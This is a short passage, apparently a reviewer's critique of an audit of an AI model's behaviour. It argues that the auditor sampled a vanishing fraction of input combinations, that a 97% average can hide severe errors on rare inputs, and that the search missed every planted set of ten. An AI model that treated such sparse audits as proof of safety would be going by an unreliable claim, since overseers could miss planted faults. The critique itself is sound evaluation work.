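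Forty sentences have about 1.1 trillion combinations, so the auditor tested roughly one in 55 million. The 97% is an average over masked versions of one prompt, and it is consistent with an error of 173 standard deviations on one input in a million. The last clause also extends the result to text that was never in the prompt and that no run tested. Deleting that clause would help, but readers would still not know that the search missed every planted set of ten.
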